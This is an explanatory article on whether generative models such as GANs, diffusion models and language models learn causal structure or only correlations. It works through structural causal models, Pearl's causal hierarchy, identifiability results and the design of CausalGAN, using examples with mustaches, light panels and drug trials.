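# Do generative models learn causal structure or only correlations? A comparison with human causal reasoning

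## What a generative model is trained to do, and what causal structure is

A generative model is a machine learning model that produces new data, such as images, video or text, resembling its training data. The main kinds are generative adversarial networks (GANs), diffusion models, which produce most AI images and video today, and the language models behind chatbots. All of them learn chiefly from records of what happened, such as photographs, footage and written text. These records contain many regularities. Some reflect a cause, as when rain wets a street, but others do not. For example, umbrellas and wet streets often appear in the same photograph, though neither causes the other.

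Researchers disagree about whether training a model to reproduce its data can teach it what causes what, or only what tends to occur with what. The difference shows when circumstances change. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies chest X-rays with 99% accuracy because hospital watermarks correlate with the diagnosis. Such a network would fail on X-rays from a hospital that marks its images differently. People are the usual standard of comparison, since they acquire causal knowledge early. Reviewing work from developmental psychology, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) note in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that children form causal hypotheses from what they see and then test them by acting on things.

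### How a GAN learns

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, with opposed objectives.

1. The computer draws a list of random numbers, z, from a simple fixed distribution such as a Gaussian. These numbers are the model's latent variables. There are often only about a hundred of them.
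2. The generator, G, turns the list into an image, G(z).
3. The discriminator, D, takes in an image x, either a real photograph or a generated one, and outputs a number D(x) between 0 and 1. This is its estimate of the probability that x came from the training data.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the discriminator so that its output rises on real photographs and falls on generated images.
5. The algorithm then draws fresh noise and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator's output on generated images rises. The cycle repeats many thousands of times.

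The generator never receives a photograph as input. It learns about the training data only through the discriminator, whose output indicates how to change a generated image so that it passes more easily for a real one.

A single quantity expresses both objectives:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average (E) is taken over real data and the second over noise. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase V and the generator to decrease it, which makes the procedure a minimax game.

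To find where the game ends, hold the generator fixed and ask what the best discriminator would output for one particular image x. Write p_data(x) for the density of x in the real data and p_g(x) for its density among the generator's outputs. The image contributes p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x)) to V. An expression of the form a · log y + b · log(1 − y) is greatest at y = a/(a + b), so the optimal discriminator is

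D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If a type of face is three times as common in the data as among the generated images, the discriminator's optimal output for it is 0.75. If the two frequencies are equal, the optimal output is 0.5, and the discriminator does no better than chance.

Goodfellow and colleagues then substitute D* into V, which leaves the generator to minimize −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its minimum exactly when p_g = p_data, so the ideal generator reproduces the data distribution, including the proportions of rare and common faces.

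The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, but neither is true of real GANs. A generator may collapse, mapping many different noise inputs to the same image and losing the variety of the data. These failures affect how closely a GAN approaches its target but do not change the target.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to training data. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. An autoregressive language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning each possible next token a probability based on the text so far.

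All three methods aim to find the parameters that minimize some measure of discrepancy between the model's distribution and the distribution of the data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this as the aim of deep generative models in general. When the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, minimizing it is the same as making the training data as probable as possible under the model. Language models do this directly in their initial training, before any later training on human feedback. Diffusion models usually do it indirectly, through a bound on the probability, according to *Generative Models* (2026). GANs compute no such probability and learn by comparison instead, according to Chen's *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026).

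These objectives do not refer to how the world produced the data. Two generators that output the same images in the same proportions get the same score, regardless of how they compute them. Researchers disagree about whether a generator's internal computation still comes to resemble the world's causal structure, and stating that question precisely requires a definition of causal structure.

### Structural causal models

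The standard definition of causal structure comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model (SCM), as Bareinboim and colleagues formulate it, has four parts: observed variables, background or noise variables that stand for everything outside the model, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the noise. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and some of the noise variables. The functions are assignments that run only from causes to effects, so "mustache depends on gender" and "gender depends on mustache" mean different things, even though the correlation is the same in both directions.

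A causal graph is a drawing of the same model, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. It does not show how strong the effects are or what form they take.

Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, use an example from face images that is small enough to work through in full. Suppose that half of a population is male, and that 20% of men and no women have mustaches. An SCM for this population needs two assignments. Gender is the outcome of a fair coin. Mustache is 1 if the person is male and a second, independent chance event with probability 0.2 comes out positive, and otherwise it is 0. The graph is Gender → Mustache. (Age and fashion also matter, of course, and the example ignores them.)

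Conditioning means looking only at the cases in which a variable happens to have a given value. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of the 500 men have mustaches and none of the 500 women do. Conditioning on Mustache = 1 keeps those 100 people and sets aside the other 900. All 100 are men, so P(male | Mustache = 1) = 1.

Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside. The intervention do(Mustache = 1) replaces the assignment for Mustache with the constant 1, as if someone had glued a false mustache to every face in the population. This removes the arrow from Gender to Mustache, because gender no longer affects who has a mustache, but leaves the assignment for Gender unchanged. All 1,000 people now have mustaches, and 500 of them are men, so P(male | do(Mustache = 1)) = 0.5. In the celebrity photographs on which Kocaoglu's group trained its networks, most people are women, and the same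 intervention gives a population about 60% female, according to Kocaoglu (2019), a talk also titled *CausalGAN*.

In the other direction, the two operations give the same result. Among men, 20% have mustaches, and if an intervention made everybody male, 20% would have mustaches. Gender has no causes in this graph, so setting it removes no arrows.

An ideal GAN trained on photographs of this population would give mustaches to 10% of its faces, all of them male. That output is correct, but a model with the causal arrow reversed would produce it too. In the reversed model, 10% of people have mustaches by chance, having a mustache makes a person male, and everyone else is male with probability 4/9. The result is again 100 men with mustaches, 400 men without and 500 women, but do(Mustache = 1) would make the whole population male. Nobody can tell from the photographs alone which model is right.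 A reader can tell at once by using knowledge about people that the frequencies don't contain.

Two variables can also correlate because something else affects both, which is called confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an observer who learns only the sum and the difference of two dice. The dice determine both, but the sum and the difference don't affect each other. The probability that the difference is zero is 1/6, but it rises to 1 if the sum is 2, because both dice must then show 1. If someone misreports the sum as 2, the probability stays at 1/6.

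Mistaking one operation for the other can reverse a conclusion. In a second example from the same chapter, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills the rest. Most resistant patients show a symptom that no other patients have, and physicians usually prescribe the drug when they see it. In the resulting records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. But only 25% of all patients would survive if everyone were given the drug, while 40% would survive if no one were. The drug looks beneficial in the records because most of the patients who took it were resistant. A generative model that reproduced these records perfectly would also reproduce the misleading comparison.

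### The causal hierarchy and counterfactuals

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, known as the causal hierarchy. The mustache example has a different answer at each level.

| Level | Activity | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What share of people with mustaches are men? | 100% |
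| Intervention | Doing | If everyone were given a mustache, what share of people with mustaches would be men? | 50% |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | This woman has no mustache. If she had been given one, would she be a man? | No |

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, and one that can answer questions about interventions can also answer questions about association. The reverse does not hold in general. In Pearl's example, a shop's records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. But the shop can't tell from sales data alone what would happen if it doubled the price of toothpaste, because past price rises occurred under other conditions. Answering that question requires an experiment, or assumptions about the causal structure that make one unnecessary. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the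 same levels and lists supervised and unsupervised learning under association. Most training of generative models is unsupervised.

A counterfactual asks what would have happened in one particular case had something been different, whereas an intervention gives an answer about a whole population. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) describe the usual way to calculate a counterfactual in three steps. Abduction infers the noise for this case from what was observed, action changes the variable in question, and prediction recomputes everything else with the inferred noise held fixed.

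The gender of the woman in the table shows how her first coin fell, so that value is now fixed. Setting Mustache to 1 doesn't change the assignment for Gender, so recomputing gives a woman with a mustache. Often the observation leaves some of the noise undetermined. For example, we might ask whether the same woman would have had a mustache if she had been a man. Her lack of a mustache doesn't show how the second chance event turned out, because that event makes no difference in women, so the best available answer is a probability of 20%.

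*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that leaving out a step of the procedure gives a lower level of the hierarchy. The procedure answers only questions of association if it skips changing the variable, and questions about interventions if it skips the inference about the individual case.

In the medical example, that inference lowers the estimated share of untreated patients who died but would have been saved by the drug from 25% to about 2%. The drug saves resistant patients, who make up a quarter of the population. But a resistant patient would probably have shown the symptom and received the drug, and might well have survived without it, so only about 2% of the untreated patients who died were resistant. No trial could measure this figure directly, because nobody can treat a patient who has already died. Some other counterfactual quantities can be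 measured. Yang and Bareinboim's *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* describes recent experimental designs that can measure, for instance, how people who would habitually follow one diet fare when assigned another.

Knowing the causal graph and the effect of every intervention may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that two models can match on both and still imply different counterfactuals for individual cases. Suppose half of all patients recover with a pill and half recover without it. The pill might reverse each patient's outcome, so that those who would have stayed ill recover and those who would have recovered stay ill. Or each patient's outcomes with and without the pill might be independent, with a one-half chance of recovery either way. A trial of any size could not distinguish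 between these two accounts. But if a patient took the pill and recovered, the chance that they would have recovered without it is zero on the first account and one half on the second.

The survey *World Models* (2026) applies the same three-step calculation to world models, which are internal representations that a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including after an action. It concludes that accurate prediction is not enough for reliable counterfactuals. The learned representation must also have the right causal structure, and the data must be sufficient to determine that structure.

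### What it could mean for a model to learn causal structure

The debate often runs together three questions, and a model may do well on one of them and badly on another.

One question is whether the model's variables match the causes in the world. For faces, the network would need one variable for gender and another for mustaches, with the second computed from the first. Ordinary training does not require this. The latent variables of a GAN start as random numbers with no assigned meaning, and Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2023) observe in *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* that they often have no clear interpretation, whereas the variables of an SCM are defined by their causal relations.

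Another question is whether parts inside the network cause features of its output. A trained generator is a mechanism that is unusually convenient for experiments, since a researcher can set any internal number to any value and run the network again. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (2018) does this with internal variables of image generators, and *Causality–Δ* (2026) examines which latent dimensions causally influence which generated features in a newer kind of generator. These experiments are true interventions, but on the network rather than the world that the images depict. For example, a unit might add a mustache when a researcher switches it on, and also broaden the jaw and shorten the hair. That unit would cause male features in the picture, but mustaches do not cause maleness in people, so the experiment would have found a real cause inside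 a network that misrepresents causes in the world.

The remaining question is whether the model's outputs change correctly when conditions change. If a user asks for a woman with a false mustache, the picture should still show a woman. If a video begins with a cup on a table and the table is then pulled away, the cup should fall. One can test this without examining the network's internals. But a model can also give the right answer by reproducing an association from its training data, which may have included photographs of women in false mustaches at costume parties. These tests are therefore more informative the further the altered scene is from anything in the training data.

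There are three main positions in this dispute. Pearl holds that fitting data yields only correlations. He argues that a system stays at the level of association as long as it optimizes some property of observed data and refers to nothing outside them, and that "the nature of our objective function does not matter". A second camp holds that neural networks can represent causal structure but that someone must design it in. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a network able to express any structural causal model (SCM) needs structural assumptions before its answers about interventions can be trusted. CausalGAN, an early attempt to supply such assumptions, builds a given causal graph into its generator. The third position is that causal structure emerges from good enough prediction, and its main support is a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt.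 As *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) summarizes it, any agent that copes with shifts in its data must have implicitly acquired an approximate causal model of the world.

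## The case that fitting data yields only correlations

### Pearl's claim

Pearl's best-known statement of his position is that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". He explained the remark in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Curve fitting means choosing a function that matches recorded data. Fitting a straight line to points on a graph involves adjusting two numbers, while training a large neural network involves adjusting billions. Pearl told the magazine that the results impressed him because researchers had not expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems.

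His objection concerns questions that fitting data cannot answer. One of his examples is the barometer, whose reading falls before a storm. A network trained on weather records could learn to predict storms from barometer readings. But an equation relating the two works equally well in both directions, and nothing in it shows that the storm moves the needle or that pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm.

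Pearl (2019) argues in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* that deep learning is still curve fitting even when engineers take care to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes accidents of its training sample. A common defence of deep learning is that this precaution makes it more than curve fitting. Pearl replies that it changes only the objective. A network that avoids overfitting comes closer to the true frequencies in the world, but those frequencies are still associations.

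In the same article, Pearl limits the claim by exempting prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where questions about interventions and counterfactuals matter less. A face generator that only has to produce faces like those in its training set therefore loses nothing by learning only correlations. Correlations are not enough when a user wants to know what would happen under a change that the data don't record.

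*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* goes further. It classifies virtually all current language and diffusion models as systems that learn only from observation, and describes such systems as "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", meaning association. On this view, any causal reasoning they appear to do must come from regularities in their training data. The theorem behind "provably" is narrower than this conclusion.

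### Three causal models that fit the same data

A small example illustrates most of the argument. Suppose a camera takes 1,000 photographs of a panel with two lights, X and Y. Both lights are on in 400 photographs, both are off in 400, only X is on in 100, and only Y is on in 100. Each light is therefore on in half of the photographs, and the two lights match in 80% of them.

At least three kinds of wiring could produce these photographs.

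- **X controls Y.** A coin toss sets X. Y copies X, except that a fault reverses it 20% of the time.
- **Y controls X.** A coin toss sets Y. X copies Y, with the same 20% fault.
- **A hidden switch controls both.** A coin toss sets a switch behind the panel. X copies the switch exactly, and Y copies it with a 20% fault. No wire connects the two lights.

Now suppose someone forces X on. If X controls Y, Y comes on 80% of the time. Under the other two wirings, forcing X on has no effect on Y, which is still on half the time.

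| Wiring | P(Y=1 \| X=1) | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | P(X=1 \| do(Y=1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X controls Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y controls X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden switch | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column of numbers is the same throughout because all three wirings produce identical photographs. A GAN would therefore get the same score whichever wiring its internal computation mirrored. Forcing each light on in turn would quickly show which wiring is the real one, but the photographs were taken without any such intervention.

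More photographs would not determine how often Y comes on when X is forced on. Out of every 1,000 photographs, X is already on in 500, and Y is on in 400 of those. Forcing X on changes nothing in these cases. X is off in the other 500, and the photographs don't show whether Y would have come on if X had been on. It might have done so in all 500 cases or in none. If the panel can have both a direct wire and a hidden switch, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) can therefore lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9. More photographs would only make the estimates of those two limits more precise.

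Statisticians say that the effect is not identifiable. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable if all the models under consideration that yield the same observational data also give that quantity the same value. Whether a quantity is identifiable therefore depends on which models are under consideration. If an electrician guaranteed that the panel had no hidden switch and that no signal ran from Y to X, only one wiring would remain, and the answer would be 0.8.

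Observing more variables doesn't always help either. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with three variables in a chain. In the panel version, X controls a third light, Z, which controls Y, and each connection has a fault rate of, say, 10%. The reverse chain, from Y through Z to X, produces all eight combinations of lights with the same frequencies. But when X is forced on, Y is on 82% of the time in the forward chain and 50% of the time in the reverse one.

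### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers SCMs with no causal loops and finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values. For almost any such model, complete knowledge of one level of the hierarchy is not enough to answer every question at the next level.

The result holds without exception between association and intervention. For every SCM, there is another that produces the same observational data but predicts a different outcome for some intervention. If the variables in the true model depend on one another, the other model can produce the same data with a single hidden variable that sets all the observed ones, like the hidden switch, so that intervening on one observed variable never affects another.

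If the variables in the true model are unrelated, the rival contains an effect that does not show up in the data, so the absence of a correlation does not rule out a cause. Suppose that half of all patients take a drug, half recover, and the records show no relation between the two. The drug may be useless, or a quarter of all patients may need it to recover and not receive it. The records would look the same in either case, but in the second, giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

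Experiments close this gap but leave another, between interventions and counterfactuals. The earlier example of the pill showed that a trial can leave individual counterfactuals open. A simpler pair of models shows that a trial may not even reveal whether a treatment affects anyone. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether a patient gets a treatment (X = 1) or not (X = 0). Another fair coin, U, stands for everything else about the patient, and Y = 1 means that the patient survives. Consider two models:

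- **Y = U.** The treatment makes no difference to anyone.
- **Y = X xor U.** The operation "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The treatment reverses every patient's outcome.

| | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | Y = X xor U, untreated | Y = X xor U, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with U = 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| Patients with U = 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

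Every column contains one death and one survival, and the two rows are equally likely. Both models therefore predict that half of the patients survive, whether everyone gets the treatment or no one does. For the ordinary records, both also predict that each combination of treatment and outcome makes up a quarter of the cases.

Suppose a patient received the treatment and died. If Y = U, then U = 0, and the patient would have died without the treatment too. If Y = X xor U, then U = 1, and the patient would have survived without it. Bareinboim and colleagues, who use an equivalent pair of models, point out that questions of blame depend on this difference. A generative model trained on the results of every possible trial would still have no basis for choosing between the two causal models.

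Here the theorem does allow exceptions. Suppose Y copies X perfectly, so that forcing X on always turns Y on and forcing it off always turns Y off. Any model that agrees with those experiments must make Y follow X in every case, so the experiments also determine all the counterfactuals. But if the copying fails once in a thousand times, then for a failure where X is on and Y is off, experiments no longer determine whether Y would have been on if X had been off.

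These exceptions form a set of measure zero. Measure generalizes length and area. A single point on a line has length zero, and the probability of picking that exact point at random is zero, although the point exists. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly explain that if someone drew SCMs at random, using any smooth probability distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. Perfect copying is an exception because it requires an error rate of exactly zero.

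It is easy to read too much into the phrase. The mechanisms of the world are not random draws, and many, such as a working light switch, are very nearly deterministic. The theorem also does not measure how much the rival answers differ. Two models count as distinct whether their answers are 0 and 1 or differ only in the tenth decimal place.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures, for some worst cases, how much more information is needed to answer questions about interventions than questions about observations. In the family of models it constructs, a fixed amount of information specifies every observational answer, however many variables there are. The information needed to specify the answers about interventions grows with the square of the number of variables, and even infinite observational data would not supply it. The gap may be smaller in typical systems.

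Conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed for associations, whether or not one uses Pearl's notation. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also start from this premise in *Causal Inference*, where they compare three formal causal frameworks.

### Why a more powerful network does not help

A large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, but Xia and colleagues show that it may not learn the right causal model, however much data it is trained on. They distinguish expressiveness, which is whether some setting of the network's weights represents the true causal model, from learnability, which is whether the data lead training to that setting and not to another.

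They study neural causal models, which are SCMs whose functions are neural networks. They prove that for any SCM in the class they consider, some neural causal model gives identical answers at all three levels of the hierarchy. But they also prove that the hierarchy theorem applies to these networks, so for almost any true model, another network reproduces the observational data perfectly and gives wrong answers about interventions.

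In the panel example, a network flexible enough to represent all three wirings can reach the lowest possible training error with any of them, so minimizing the error doesn't favor one over the others. Extra capacity can make the problem worse, since a larger network can represent more wirings that fit the data equally well.

Xia and colleagues also compared two models on simulated data from four causal graphs. One was an ordinary generative model trained to make the data as probable as possible, and the other was a neural causal model with the correct graph built in. Both fitted the data better as the number of samples grew, but the ordinary model's estimate of the causal effect was wrong for three of the four graphs. It was right only for the graph in which conditioning on the cause and intervening on it give the same result.

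This experiment illustrates the theorem but adds little to it. An ordinary generative model has no defined procedure for answering questions about interventions, so the researchers used its conditional probabilities as its answers. The result shows what happens when someone treats a correlation as an effect, but not what the network represented internally.

According to the "platonic representation" hypothesis, networks trained on different data and tasks increasingly arrive at similar internal representations, perhaps because they are all approaching an accurate model of reality. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) objects to a strict reading of this hypothesis, in which the shared representation would contain everything needed to answer causal questions. If two different causal processes generate the same observations, no function of those observations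 can answer every causal question correctly for both. Many networks trained on photographs of the panel might all come to represent the hidden switch, but their agreement would not be evidence that the switch exists.

### Why latent variables need not match real factors

The panel example assumes that the model's variables are the two lights. An image generator starts from latent variables with no assigned meaning, which adds a further problem because many different sets of latent variables produce the same images.

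Suppose that face width and skin brightness vary independently in a population, each following a bell curve. A GAN might have a latent variable z₁ that controls width and another, z₂, that controls brightness, both drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Now define two new variables:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Random draws of z₁ and z₂, plotted against each other, form a round cloud. The values a and b are the coordinates of the same points on axes tilted by 45 degrees. Because the cloud is round, a and b are also independent standard Gaussians. Another generator could take a and b as its inputs, recover z₁ as (a + b)/√2 and z₂ as (a − b)/√2 in its first layer, and then proceed exactly as the original generator does.

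The two generators produce the same faces in the same proportions, so no discriminator could tell them apart. But raising a makes a face wider and brighter, and raising b makes it wider and darker, so neither variable corresponds to a real factor. Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many equivalent generators.

Statisticians knew this problem from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from recordings that mix them, such as the voices of several people talking at once. An algorithm can recover the sources, apart from their order and scale, if the mixing is linear and the sources aren't Gaussian, but not if the mixing can be any nonlinear function, as in an image generator. Stretching the sources into Gaussians, rotating them and stretching them back gives a different set of independent sources that fits the same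 data. In 2019 Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result about "disentangled" representations, in which each latent variable is supposed to capture one real factor. Without assumptions about the model and the data, no method that learns from unlabelled examples can guarantee that the variables match the real factors.

Later research has looked for assumptions that are sufficient for identifying causal representations. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts these methods by whether they rely on observational, interventional or counterfactual data. Some use only observational data.

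*Learning by Analogy* (2025), for example, proves that a layered model can recover each latent variable separately, up to reordering, along with the graph that connects them. The proof requires that the variables in each layer be independent of one another once the layer above is known, that the probabilities vary smoothly, and that each image determine its latent variables uniquely. The last condition is hard to meet with photographs, because when a car completely hides a bicycle, the image does not determine whether the bicycle is there.

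*Beyond the Black Box* (2025) relies on the principle of causal minimality, which holds that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. For images, the paper takes this to mean that concepts have few connections to one another. Even with this assumption, the data must contain enough variation. If knights and horses always appear together, a model learns a single knight-and-horse concept, and only pictures of one without the other can separate them.

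The impossibility results therefore apply to learning without assumptions. Researchers now know several sets of assumptions that make it possible to learn causal structure, but an ordinary GAN does not impose them. Its latent variables are also independent by construction, whereas causes in the world often affect one another. At best, the latent variables could correspond to the noise variables of an SCM, and the network would compute gender, age and mustaches from them.

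### How far the argument reaches

These results show that fitting data doesn't guarantee the right causal model, but none of them shows that a particular network has the wrong one. If X does control Y, a generator that first computes X and then computes Y from it has the right causal model, even though a different model could have fit the photographs equally well. The hierarchy theorem can't be used to predict which model training will find. It supports the claim that observational data alone can't justify a causal conclusion, but it doesn't establish that networks are "provably restricted to Level 1", which is a claim about what they contain.

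Ordinary prediction has no such guarantee either. Infinitely many functions fit any training set, and no finite set of photographs determines what the next one will look like. Networks still predict unseen data well because their design and training happen to favour functions that match patterns in the world. The same bias might also favour the right causal models.

Causal claims differ from ordinary predictions, though, in an important way that supports Pearl. Engineers can test ordinary predictions on data withheld from training and discard the networks that do badly. All three models of the panel would pass every such test. A network could be right about causes, but these tests would not favour it over one that was wrong.

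The argument also assumes that the data are purely observational. Pearl has softened on this point for text. In an interview with Amstat News (2023), he acknowledged that "You can learn a lot of causal information from books." A forum post, *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, welcomed this as a reversal. The change is smaller than that, because a book can report the results of experiments, and his original argument concerned systems that passively observe. The reply that training data already contain interventions is much stronger for a language model than for a GAN trained on photographs of faces.

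The theorem applies to people too, because it concerns what data can determine, whatever the learner. A child who only watched the panel could not work out the wiring either. Pearl attributes human success to experiments and prior assumptions. Children learn the effects of actions by playing with things, and, as he told Amstat News, people are born with a causal template that they update as they learn. A machine could also experiment and start with assumptions, and Pearl expects this to happen. In the Quanta interview he predicted that humans would program models of reality into machines, perhaps within ten years, and that machines would later propose and test such models themselves.

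### How an assumption can identify the direction of cause

The remaining condition is that the learner makes no assumptions about causal structure. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. Much of the research in their field is about which conclusions become possible once a researcher adds an assumption, and some of these assumptions are mild.

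Faithfulness is the assumption that variables are statistically independent only because of the structure of the causal graph, and not because several effects happen to cancel exactly. Suppose lights X and Y are unrelated, and a third light, Z, is on exactly when at least one of them is. If Z is on and X is off, then Y must be on, so X and Y become related once Z is known. A chain running through Z gives the opposite pattern, in which X and Y are related until Z is known. Given faithfulness and no hidden causes, photographs of the lights alone would show that the arrows run from X and Y into Z.

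With only two variables, that method has nothing to work with. But an assumption about noise can be enough. In an additive noise model, the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause:

Y = f(X) + N

For example, let X be the roll of a fair die, and let Y be X plus N, where N is 0 or 1 depending on a coin toss. An observer sees many pairs of X and Y but doesn't know which came first.

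The additive noise model fits from X to Y. Whatever number the die shows, Y is equally likely to be that number or one more, so the noise has the same distribution for every value of X.

An additive-noise model fails from Y to X. If Y is 1, X must be 1, and if Y is 7, X must be 6, so there is no noise in either case. But if Y is 4, X is equally likely to be 3 or 4. The amount of noise depends on Y, whatever the function. An observer who assumes that one variable causes the other through additive noise can therefore conclude, without intervening on the die, that X causes Y.

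Pearl describes a version of this idea that Shimizu and colleagues proposed in 2006 for linear relationships. Adding independent noise to a variable tends to make its distribution more like a bell curve, so the variable with the more bell-shaped distribution is probably the effect. In the example, the six values of X are equally common, while the extreme values of Y, 1 and 7, are half as common as the others. Hoyer and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear relationships in 2008.

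The method fails when the relationship is linear and both the cause and the noise are exactly Gaussian, because an additive noise model then fits in both directions. It also fails for the panel of two lights, because a 20% chance of reversal explains the data equally well whether the signal runs from X to Y or from Y to X.

None of this contradicts the hierarchy theorem. A mechanism that ran from Y to X could produce the same pairs of numbers. It would pick Y, with 1 and 7 half as likely as the other values, and then toss a coin to choose X only if Y was between 2 and 6. This mechanism fits the data equally well, but the observer rejects it because it is not an additive noise model. Pearl warns that the errors in any such inference may be large if the true structure differs from the assumed one and the data fit both equally well.

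Ordinary generative models are trained without explicit assumptions of additive noise, faithfulness or minimality. But their architecture and training algorithm make some functions easier to learn than others, which could act as an implicit assumption. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) proposes that a network learns to predict effects from causes faster than causes from effects, which would be a clue to causal direction. Such a clue can work only if the data differ in the two directions. In photographs of the panel, X and Y are interchangeable, so predicting Y from X is the same task as predicting X from Y, and a network would take equally long to learn either. The data for faces, streets and falling cups are far less symmetrical, but the theorem can't establish whether the biases of actual networks favor the true causes.

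## The case that causal structure must be designed in

A second group of researchers writes assumptions about cause and effect into a network before training, instead of relying on ordinary training happening to favor the true causes. CausalGAN, the source of the mustache example, shows how this works and what people have to supply.

### How CausalGAN follows a causal graph

In an ordinary GAN, a single network turns all the noise into the entire output. Kocaoglu and colleagues observe that this design also corresponds to a causal graph, in which a hidden variable causes everything observable. This graph resembles the light panel with the hidden switch, where forcing one light on had no effect on the other.

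CausalGAN instead has a separate small network for each variable. For the graph Gender → Mustache, one network turns noise into a value for gender. A second network takes that value and separate noise, and outputs a value for mustache. No path leads from mustache back to gender. To condition on Mustache = 1, a researcher runs the generator many times and keeps only the outputs with mustaches. To intervene, the researcher replaces the second network's output with 1 and leaves the first network unchanged.

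This wiring matters because, if there are no hidden confounders, a model with the right causal graph that fits the observational data also predicts the effects of interventions correctly. The probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. In the example, the product is P(gender) · P(mustache | gender). An intervention deletes the factor for the variable it sets and keeps the rest, so do(Mustache = 1) leaves P(gender) unchanged. Two models that share a graph and match on the observational data therefore match on every intervention.

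The group applied this to photographs in two stages because they found it difficult to train labels and images together. The data come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes/no labels such as Male, Mustache, Bald and Smiling. In the first stage, a network called the Causal Controller learns to generate only the labels, following the graph. In the second, an image generator produces a face from those labels and fresh noise.

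The face must look real and match its labels. Besides the usual discriminator, this stage uses two networks that estimate labels from images, a Labeler trained on real photographs and an Anti-Labeler trained on generated ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the Labeler's estimates are right and the Anti-Labeler's are wrong.

The second aim prevents a shortcut. If only the Labeler were used, the generator could produce the same face with an enormous mustache whenever the label was 1. The Anti-Labeler would soon learn to label that face without error, which would raise the generator's loss.

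When both networks are at their best, the Labeler outputs p_data(l | x), the probability of label l given image x among real photographs, and the Anti-Labeler outputs p_g(l | x), the same probability among generated images. Their combined contribution to the generator's loss is the average, over generated images, of

log [p_g(l | x) / p_data(l | x)]

This average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reaches zero only when generated images are exactly as informative about their labels as real ones. The rest of the loss pushes the overall distribution of generated images toward that of real images. Kocaoglu's group proves that the total loss is lowest if and only if the generated images for each label have the same distribution as the real images with that label. In practice, the two label terms conflict late in training, so the group phases out the Anti-Labeler's term over the first few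 thousand steps.

The generated faces differ between conditioning and intervention. Conditioning on Mustache = 1 gives only men, while do(Mustache = 1) gives both men and women with mustaches. For lipstick, conditioning gives only women, and intervention gives both sexes. Weaker correlations are harder to see in the images. In the data, conditioning on an open mouth raises the share of smiling faces from 48% to 76%, but according to the paper, its ten sample images may be too few to show this increase.

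### What CausalGAN cannot find out for itself

Kocaoglu and colleagues supply the causal graph themselves. They also assume that no hidden variable affects two labels at once, though they concede in a footnote that this may be false even for gender and mustaches. They write that if some arrows in the graph are wrong, conditional samples will still be correct but interventional ones will not.

One of their experiments shows that a user would get little warning if the causal arrows pointed the wrong way. They trained the Causal Controller on a graph with an arrow between every pair of labels, and then on the same graph with every arrow reversed. Both versions fitted the labels almost perfectly. Yet with the arrow running from Mustache to Male, do(Mustache = 1) would produce only men, as in the reversed model described earlier. A sparser graph fitted worse because it left out dependencies that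 the data contain. A user can therefore detect missing arrows from the fit, but in this experiment could not have told which way the arrows should point.

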